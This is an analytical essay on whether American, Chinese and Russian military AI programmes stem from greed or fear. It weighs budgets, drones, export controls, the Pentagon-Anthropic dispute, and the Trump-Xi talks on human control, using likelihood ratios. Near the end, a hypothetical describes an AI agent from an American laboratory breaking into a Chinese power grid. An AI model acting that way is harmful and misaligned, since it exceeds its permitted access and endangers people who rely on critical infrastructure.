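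Western writers usually quote only Putin's sentence about ruling the world. Kania (2017), for example, quotes it alone in the opening pages of a report on Chinese military AI. In context, Putin was at least as worried about another country's dominance as he was hopeful about Russia's. Russia was well behind the United States and China in AI, so he gave up nothing by offering to share the technology. His comparison with nuclear technology wasn't entirely reassuring either, because Russia sells other countries nuclear power stations but not nuclear weapons.

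Putin's belief closely resembles Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and it is just as weak a guide to motive.

### Russian doctrine and the fear of Western technology

Russian officers worried about Western military technology long before modern AI. In 1984 Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned that accurate weapons linked to automated reconnaissance would make conventional forces vastly more destructive. In a 2013 article Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, wrote that fully robotic units might soon fight on their own. He asked how Russia should fight a "robotized" enemy and what machines it would need. In the military doctrine that Putin approved in December 2014, officials listed the growth of NATO's power first among external military dangers and expected modern wars to involve precision weapons, drones and robotic equipment.

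The four reasons that served to sort American and Chinese statements also fit the Russian ones.

| Reason | Russian evidence |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to get past American defences |
| Dominance | Putin's prediction about ruling the world, softened by his offer to share |
| Efficiency | Calls for faster, more automatic weapons during the war in Ukraine |
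| Fear of falling behind | Gerasimov's question about a robotized enemy |

Putin presented Poseidon in March 2018 along with other new weapons, and described them as an answer to the missile defences that the United States had built since leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. He said that nobody had listened to Russia before, so "listen to us now". The CSET article reports that Poseidon is meant to be able to operate autonomously, and describes a scenario in which one loses its way and enters another state's waters. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so its operators might struggle to call it back. Like the designers of Perimeter, the people who ordered Poseidon seem to have worried more about losing the ability to retaliate than about what the machine might do by mistake. A weapon that guarantees retaliation can also protect a government while it attacks a neighbour.

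In November 2024 Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine that allows Russia to consider using nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that a massive attack by aircraft, missiles or drones has been launched and is crossing its border. A warning system that mistook decoys for such an attack would give leaders false information as they decided whether to use nuclear weapons.

Putin has also described foreign AI as a cultural threat. At a conference in Moscow in November 2023, he complained that Western AI models ignored or cancelled Russian culture, and called a foreign AI monopoly in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. His concern is similar to Beijing's fear of ideas that weaken party rule. It gives Russia a reason to build its own models, but it is little evidence of how the Russian army would use them.

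### The war in Ukraine and Russian intent

The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Russia more urgent reasons to want military AI. Both armies jam the radio signals that connect drones to their operators, so a drone that can recognise a target and finish its attack without that connection is more likely to hit. Russia was also losing soldiers faster than it could recruit them in 2026, according to Ferguson's figures. In August 2022 an official said the defence ministry had created a department for AI. That December, Putin told the ministry's leaders that the most effective weapons were ones that worked quickly and almost automatically, and urged them to use AI at all levels of decision-making.

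These needs are more credible than most official reasons because Ukraine has the same ones. Since March 2022, Russian law has allowed prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces, which makes failures harder to learn about. Pro-war bloggers have still complained about shortages of drones and radios, and their complaints are useful evidence because the bloggers want Russia to win.

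The invasion itself is strong evidence of hostile intent, and Russia's annexations and Putin's statements show that Russia wants territory. In September 2022 Russia claimed to annex four Ukrainian provinces, none of which it fully controlled. Putin had argued in a 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in June 2022 he compared his task to that of Peter the Great, who he said had taken back Russian land.

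Some scholars, including John Mearsheimer, blame the war in Ukraine largely on NATO's expansion toward Russia. Moscow did demand in December 2021 that NATO stop expanding, and a government can be both greedy and afraid. But Russia's response to Finland joining NATO is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Finland's membership more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, yet Putin said in May 2022 that Finnish and Swedish membership posed no direct threat in itself, and Russia moved many of its troops away from the Finnish border to fight in Ukraine. A government driven mainly by fear of NATO would probably have kept them there.

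Russia's invasion of Ukraine doesn't show that it built military AI in order to conquer the country. Gerasimov wrote about robotic units in 2013, and Russia tested uncrewed weapons in Syria years before the full invasion. The original plan for February 2022 relied on armoured columns and airborne troops reaching Kyiv within days. Autonomous drones became important after that plan failed and the conflict became a long war of attrition and electronic jamming. Even with no aggressive aims toward its neighbours, Russia would have had reason to study robots, because it had a weaker air force than NATO's and a long border.

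Russia's intent matters more in how it uses military AI than in why it began developing it. Even if the programme began out of fear of NATO, it now helps an army that is taking another country's land, and Ukraine has to defend itself against Russian drones whatever led Russia to design them. Russia's neighbours will learn more about its reasons if the fighting stops. If the programme exists mainly for this war, Russia will probably order fewer attack drones and keep those suited to guarding its borders. If it goes on building the forces it would need for an invasion while its neighbours reduce theirs, they will have good reason to expect it to invade again.

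## Spending, deployed weapons and export controls

A government gives something up when it buys a weapon, skips a test or refuses to sell its best chips to a rival, but not when it merely calls its AI defensive. Even so, the strength of an act as evidence of greed depends on how much more likely greedy states are to do it than security-seeking ones. If they are twice as likely, the ratio is 2, and seeing the act raises the estimated chance that a state is greedy from 50% to 67%. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. Nobody can measure these ratios for military AI, so any figure is a rough judgment, but readers can dispute a number more easily than a word like "suggestive".

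### What each government spends

For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion to spend on AI, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*. Of this, $46 billion would build government-owned computing centres over several years, which officials say they need "to win the AI arms race". The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the total also covers joint command and control, including the Maven targeting system. The Pentagon lists drones and defences against drones separately, at more than $74 billion.

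The best public estimate of China's military spending on AI uses data from 2020. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET examined 343 AI-related contracts from that year and estimated that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment, roughly 1% of China's official defence budget. The estimate leaves out secret contracts, and the money probably bought more than it would have in the United States because Chinese engineers cost less. Spending has very likely grown since, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say by how much.

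No reliable estimate exists of Russia's spending on military AI, because Russia doesn't publish a figure and wartime secrecy covers most of its drone purchases. Its total military spending rose by about 38% in 2024, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

### Whether this is an arms race

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* he used a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. According to Wallace, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race two comparable rivals both exceed 10%, and sometimes reach 20 or 25%, because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7%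 of its budget, and concluded that this was far too little to qualify as an arms race. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was still about 1%. He called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition", in which the armed forces that learn to use AI well gain the advantage.

The ordinary 2026 request includes $12.5 billion for AI, or about 1.1% of the total, which is close to Scharre's figure. Another $46 billion for AI computing is in a separate $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass through a special budget procedure. With that package, the whole defence budget would rise by about 42%, and AI would take 4% of the Pentagon's share.

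Congress will probably not pass the package. After the November elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that it was probably no longer under consideration. Later that month, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence budget, said Congress was out of time. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reports that the final budget will probably be closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion President Trump wanted. Trump's figure was a 42% rise, which implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion, so the outcome Coons described would mean little or no growth.

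| Wallace's condition | Evidence in 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Both rivals' military spending grows by more than about 10% a year | Washington asked for 42% and will probably get far less. China's official budget grew by a little over 7% a year from 2022 to 2025. | No |
| Rivalry drives the growth, not domestic causes | American officials cite the AI race but also promise jobs. | Partly |
| The rivals are comparable and watch each other closely | The United States and China do. | Yes |

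So Scharre is still right by Wallace's definition. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds some support, since it puts American defence spending at 3.22% of national income, well below the Cold War average.

A weakness in his argument is that a share of the budget measures how large AI spending is, while Wallace's test is about how fast it grows. An increase from $5 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2027 is growth of about 14% a year before adjusting for inflation, though the two figures don't count quite the same things.

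The Pentagon asked for much faster growth at the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, which develops and buys drones. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, but only $1 billion of that was in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Senators offer an extra $3 billion in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If that comes on top of the $1 billion, the office will have nearly 18 times as much money as the year before, which is growth at the speed of an arms race, even if the American budget as a whole isn't growing that fast.

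None of this is strong evidence of motive, because in Richardson's model ambitious and fearful states can build up to the same level. A likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of greed seems generous for the American AI request, and it would raise the probability of greed only from 50% to 52%. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that $14.4 billion of the $53.6 billion drone programme would pay for defences against enemy drones at over 250 sites. This is slight evidence of fear, since a frightened state would want these defences most, although an aggressor also has bases to protect.

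Domestic motives are easier to see. A slide for the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists "More Jobs" above "More Strength". Todd Harrison, a budget analyst quoted in *Trump 1 and half Trillion Defense Plan Draws Rare Republican Pushback*, doubted that the Pentagon had a complete plan for so much money. ExecutiveGov reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone funding if the special package failed. But the senators added about $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35 fighters, more than they added for DAWG. A legislature mainly afraid of losing an AI race would probably have divided the money differently.

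### Target-finding software in recent wars

American forces already use AI to find targets. On February 2, 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three of its soldiers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the American command for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for strikes that month, and that people checked its results at every step. The command had also tried software that recommended which weapons to use and in what order, and found that it often did worse than people. American forces reportedly also used AI in their 2026 operations in Venezuela and Iran.

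The best-documented case is Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender to *+972 Magazine*. Lavender rated how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000. The officers said the army knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man. At that error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked by mistake, and checking that a target was male would have caught very few of those errors. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts had to verify each target independently.

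Software of this kind would help any army that has more images and intercepted calls than its analysts can handle, so the ratio is about 1. The case is more informative about the fear of losing control. A commander who feared the software's mistakes would give officers enough time to find them. If the six officers told the truth, the army wanted the extra targets more than it feared the mistakes, at least in the first weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

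### Jamming, manpower and autonomous drones

Most attack drones in Ukraine have a human pilot, who steers by the drone's video feed. Scharre told Rodriguez in 2025 that tens of thousands of drones were at the front, most of them flown by remote control, and that they didn't really cooperate with one another. The drones are most vulnerable at the end of an attack, when they drop low and get close to the enemy's jammers, because the video breaks up and the pilot misses.

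AI can partly compensate when a drone loses its link to the pilot. The pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the software locks on to the image and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, or sometimes further. Such a drone is only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, unlike Russia's V2U.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army needs about 667 drones to hit 100 targets at a 15% hit rate, and about 133 at 75%. If each crew can fly ten attacks a day, an invented figure, those 100 hits take about 67 crew-days without the software and 13 with it. An army short of soldiers therefore saves both drones and crew time. Both Russia and Ukraine are short of soldiers, and Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024.

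None of this requires a state to change its goals. Ukraine is trying to expel an invader and Russia is trying to take land, yet both fitted their drones with similar software once jamming became heavy. This comparison puts the ratio for this kind of autonomy at almost exactly 1.

Fibre-optic drones support the same conclusion. Since 2024 both armies have flown large numbers of these drones, which a human pilot controls until impact. Each drone unrolls a thin cable that carries the video and can't be jammed. An army that wanted autonomy for its own sake would have little use for them. Both armies seem to want whatever hits the target, and they will probably rely more on AI where a cable is too short or too heavy.

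Manpower explains much less about the United States and China. The US Army missed its recruiting goal by about 15,000 soldiers in 2022 but met its 2025 goal months early. The Pentagon asked for far more drone money after the shortage had eased. China has about two million people in its armed forces.

### What China displays and builds

China isn't at war, so outsiders see mostly what it chooses to show them. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, very large underwater drones and four-legged robots. A government would show off such machines whether it wanted to deter an attack or intimidate Taiwan, so the parade is nearly worthless as evidence of motive.

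China's new landing barges are more telling, though they have nothing to do with AI. Photographed in early 2025, they raise themselves on legs off a beach and link together into a long pier. Trucks and tanks could drive along it from ships to the shore, even where an enemy had wrecked the ports. China doesn't need such piers to defend its own coast. A government preparing to take Taiwan by force is perhaps three times as likely to build them as one that only wants to defend the mainland. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now put the chance that China is preparing to take Taiwan by force at 75%. The ratio isn't higher because Beijing might build the barges to deter Taiwan from declaring independence, without having decided to invade.

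AI that sinks ships would be useful for either invasion or defence, so analysts who want to know what China intends should probably spend more time studying how many barges it has than studying its AI.

### A new American command for drones

Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026 that he wanted a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to unite the armed forces' scattered drone work. Vincent reports that the officials in charge, in a November 30 memorandum, set October 1, 2027 as its start date. They plan to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials wrote that if it doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

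*Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is supposed to make up for a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. The Pentagon had similar bureaucratic problems with Replicator, a programme it launched in 2023 to field huge numbers of cheap drones as a counter to China. By 2025 Replicator was struggling, partly because it had no permanent home or steady funding (Defense One, 2026), and the Pentagon folded it into DAWG.

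Hegseth's team calls the project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers beat a larger French army in heavy armour. Hegseth's point was that cheap weapons can beat expensive ones.

Ukraine created a separate branch for drones in 2024, and Russia announced one in November 2025. Three states with very different aims have reorganised in much the same way, so the new command is almost no evidence of American intent. The reorganisation may matter more later, because the memorandum also directs the services to set up careers in robotics, and officers whose promotions depend on drones will want to keep buying them whether or not China remains a threat.

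### Testing and the fear of losing control

How a government tests its systems is the best evidence of whether it fears them, which is a separate question from whether it is greedy. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing from 94 people to about 45. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save about $300 million a year. The armed services run their own tests, but the independent office exists because a service that wants a weapon has an interest in a good result.

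A government seriously worried about unreliable AI might still have trimmed a slow office, but a government without that worry is perhaps three times as likely to halve it just before a large expansion of AI. On that estimate, the probability that the Pentagon's leaders seriously fear losing control of their systems falls from 50% to 25%. The 2027 budget request is a little more reassuring, because officials also ask for resources to evaluate AI tools and validate autonomous systems, though their stated reason is "to expedite delivery".

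Armed forces cut tests even when no rival is pressing them. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, and in April 2000 the problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager admitted that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests. Accidents caused nearly 32% of deaths among American service members from 2006 to 2020, so the American military is used to them and won't reject a weapon merely because it sometimes fails.

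China and Russia don't publish the size of their testing offices, so outsiders can't judge them by the same measure. Public evidence of American carelessness therefore doesn't show that the United States is the most careless of the three.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On February 26, 2026, Dario Amodei publicly explained why Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such weapons more reliable, but that it had not accepted.

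Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote the same day that the department had no interest in either use. He added that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, and that the Pentagon would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. So the two sides claimed to want much the same thing but disagreed over who would decide.

Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts that a contract worth up to $200 million collapsed.

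The courts have split over the supply chain risk label. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She blocked the label, the order to agencies and a ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label in a separate and narrower case, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

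The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and no general wants to discover a supplier's objections during a battle. That would justify buying from someone else, but not trying to cut off the supplier's other customers. Lin's finding suggests that anger was a large part of the motive for that attempt.

The dispute is very weak evidence of greed, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. A government planning conquest would refuse limits on its weapons, but so would almost any government that disliked taking instructions from a contractor. The dispute is somewhat better evidence that the Pentagon has little fear of its own systems. If officials really had no interest in fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic's limit would have restricted them very little, yet they gave up a model they were already using rather than accept it. Officials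 who don't much fear such weapons are perhaps one and a half times as likely to do that as officials who do.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published part of it. The agreement bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and Trump ordered a revision in June.

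No Chinese or Russian company has publicly quarrelled with its defence ministry like this. The absence of such disputes does not show that the companies agree with their ministries, because a Chinese executive who refused the PLA would take a far greater personal risk than Amodei did.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Officials said China used such chips to build advanced weapons and to speed up military decisions. This argument for the controls as a way to limit a threat has some merit, because the PLA can use any chip that reaches a Chinese company. Ukrainian specialists found a computer module made by the American company Nvidia inside Russia's V2U drone, even though Washington had banned nearly all chip sales to Russia.

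The controls also look like a bid for supremacy. Three weeks before they came out, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The rules cover chips for Chinese hospitals and universities as well as for the PLA. A government worried only about weapons would prefer narrower rules but probably couldn't enforce them, since a Chinese laboratory can pass its chips or finished software to the army without any foreigner noticing. A frightened government would therefore choose broad controls too. A likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favor of greed seems right, mostly because of Sullivan's remark, and it raises a 50% estimate of greed to about 57%.

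The Trump administration's later decisions fit neither reading well. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and in July it reversed that decision. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. A president who thought these chips might decide a war, or who was bent on permanent supremacy, wouldn't sell them for a share of the proceeds. Some officials gave a strategic reason, arguing that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but the simpler explanation is that Trump wanted the money and Nvidia wanted to sell to Chinese customers.

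Beijing can't rely on the United States keeping its export controls relaxed. From Beijing's perspective, a rival that already leads in AI tried to stop China's whole economy from catching up, then relaxed the controls for reasons that could quickly change. China has put money into its own chip industry and restricted exports of minerals that American weapons need, though it later suspended some of those restrictions. Pentagon officials cite the Chinese restrictions in their 2027 budget request, where they ask for $48.8 billion to secure supplies of critical minerals. That is slightly more than they request for the computing centres intended to win the AI race.

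## Agreements, votes and refusals

A government can buy weapons and restrict exports on its own, but to reach an agreement it has to accept limits on itself. If the United States, China and Russia are all afraid of losing control of military AI, they should be willing to give something up to reduce the danger. In their diplomacy since 2024, at least two of them have said they have this fear, but none of the three has so far given up much to act on it.

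### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

This is still the clearest fear that Washington and Beijing have expressed together, but expressing it required little sacrifice. Neither government was known to want software that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. A leader who installed it would give up the most important decision he could ever make, so greedy and security-seeking governments would both sign.

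The statement also covers only the final decision. AI could still filter the warning data and recommend a response, and in the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 the warning data was wrong. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees new dangers in putting AI into the two countries' military decision-making, even if neither gives a machine control of its nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm institute SIPRI regards the statement as an important point of agreement but also sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

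### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI regulation in May, and officials then planned the first US-China talks on AI since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

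Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Shortly before the September summit, he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

At the summit, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Some observers compared the AI incident channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"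 dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Bessent was more ambitious on November 10. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be a modest concession, because a method for finding a model's weaknesses also reveals something about how its developers work.

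Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had "agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

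### What each government published

The American and Chinese accounts of these meetings differ, most of all on the Shenzhen agreement.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September, the dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting next "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next "in November 2026" |
| September, the channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
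| November, human control | Bessent: humans involved in "any military decisions" and no autonomy for "major military actions" | Xi: the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
| November, the form | A television interview by the treasury secretary | A written summary of the meeting |

The Chinese summary posted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention military decisions. The sentence about human control appears among Xi's own remarks. A separate list covers what "the two sides" agreed, mainly an action plan for a stable relationship, and does not include AI. In the earlier September summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), also, only Xi insists that AI must stay under human control.

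The only public evidence that Xi accepted a rule about military decisions is Bessent's statement. Bessent may have reported a private exchange accurately, and Chinese officials may have left it out because they didn't want to bind the PLA in writing. Or he may have heard Xi's usual sentence about human control and given it a military meaning. Readers have a small reason to be careful with American accounts. After the September summit, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese officials kept writing "AI". In the November summary, they used the American term only when reporting what Trump had said.

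In 2024, by contrast, the two governments published the same sentence, so the later, broader agreement is weaker on paper.

Even if Xi agreed to everything Bessent described, the rule would forbid very little. An autonomous drone picking out one truck is not a "major" military action. Neither is an air-defence battery firing at one aircraft, so the American army could have shot down the same friendly jets in 2003 without breaking the rule. An officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name from a computer's list would count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work in practice.

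Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Earlier that week the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

### The three-power declaration

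Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, and the three issued a "Declaration toward Peace". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to talk about nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the declaration's main subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and AI is not among them.

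The sentence about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Signing it can reveal little about a country's intent. Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France signed a version of it on January 3, 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months later, and within days Putin publicly put his nuclear forces on special alert.

### Trump's rejection of global rules

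Trump will talk to Beijing about AI but doesn't want international rules for it. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI. On the day of the September 2026 summit Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep it under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as somewhat open to boundaries and Trump as not open to them.

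The contrast is real, but it is poor evidence that Xi is more afraid than Trump. Trump thinks the United States is ahead, so he has more to lose from any rule that slows the race.

Trump's position is not quite consistent either. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, he proposed using AI to check whether countries were obeying the ban on biological weapons. He evidently accepts some international verification, but he has shown no interest in applying it to AI.

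### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons, military AI in general, and AI in nuclear command systems. Its resolutions are not binding. In most of them, governments express concern, affirm that international law applies, and ask the secretary-general for a report or more meetings.

| Subject and year | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
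| Military AI in general, 2024 | For | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI in general, 2025 | Against | For | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |

Russia voted against both the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4, and the 2024 resolution on military AI, which passed by 159 to 2. Its votes have been more consistent than China's or the United States'. China has supported the vaguer resolutions and abstained on the more specific ones, while the United States changed sides when its government changed.

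The American vote on nuclear command is the oddest. Most governments wanted nuclear states to keep humans in control of these systems, but the United States voted no, even though human control has been its own policy for years. American officials can hardly have objected to the principle, so they probably objected to the wording or to letting the General Assembly discuss American nuclear forces at all.

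Supporting a non-binding resolution commits a government to little, so a refusal can be stronger evidence of its motives than a vote in favour. Suppose 95% of governments that seriously fear losing control would sign a pledge, as would 70% of those that don't. If a government is initially 50% likely to have the fear, signing raises that probability to only 58%, while refusing lowers it to 14%. But an administration that dislikes UN resolutions on principle might refuse 60% of the time even with the fear and 80% of the time without it. A refusal then lowers the probability only to 43%. Trump's administration plainly dislikes such resolutions on principle, so its votes are much weaker evidence of recklessness than they look.

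The three powers' response to voluntary declarations outside the UN also depends on who sponsors them, which would matter less to a government motivated only by fear of losing control of its machines. At the first REAIM summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed the final text. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed it and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither did. China and Russia also did not join the declaration on responsible military AI that the Biden administration launched in 2023, although it matched much of what Chinese diplomats say in their own papers.

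### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years, under a 1980 convention on weapons that cause excessive suffering. They decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a result. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules, as the Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

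The United States had proposed a slower process, five years of work toward a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules, and its diplomats have argued for years that the existing laws of war are enough. Five years is a long time in this field, and as far as anyone outside Russia knows, Russia's V2U drone did not exist five years ago.

China's long-standing position sounds the most restrictive of the three, but China defines the weapons it considers unacceptable very narrowly. In 2018 its diplomats said they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, they said an unacceptable weapon would, among other things, be impossible to stop once activated, and be able to learn on its own and exceed its users' expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, and China could sign a ban on it and keep every drone it is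 known to have.

Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States has no equivalent office, which may be part of why its treasury secretary announced an agreement about military decisions. This is slight evidence that China takes the diplomacy more seriously than the United States does, though it doesn't show that China would accept limits that hurt its interests.

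Joining the new Geneva talks is no great concession for any of the three, because each can veto the result.

### What weak measures can still do

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, help them communicate, and might reduce the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation. She argues that critics should not judge them as arms control. Neither has any means of verification or enforcement, and neither will slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power.

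Accepting a measure such as a hotline is weak evidence of a government's motives. A government planning to take territory by force still doesn't want to start the war by mistake, so it will accept a hotline as readily as a frightened government will. This makes such measures easy to agree on, and it means that a hotline can work even between governments with bad intentions. Lonergan draws on the Cold War but warns that both AI and the present rivalry differ from what came before.

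An AI incident channel would have some close parallels in the Cold War. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. When American carrier aircraft took off toward the ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the planes were joining the war. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

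A message through such a channel has to be believable, though. In one imaginary case, an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks into the control system of a Chinese power grid, and officials in Beijing think there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered it. Washington calls to say that it was an accident. If an innocent government would make that call 95% of the time and a guilty one 60% of the time, the call lowers that estimate only to 39%. Handing over the agent's activity logs and the means to shut it down, which perhaps 80% of innocent governments and 10% of guilty ones would do, would by itself lower it to 11%. So the channel will be far more useful if the two sides agree in advance what evidence they will exchange.

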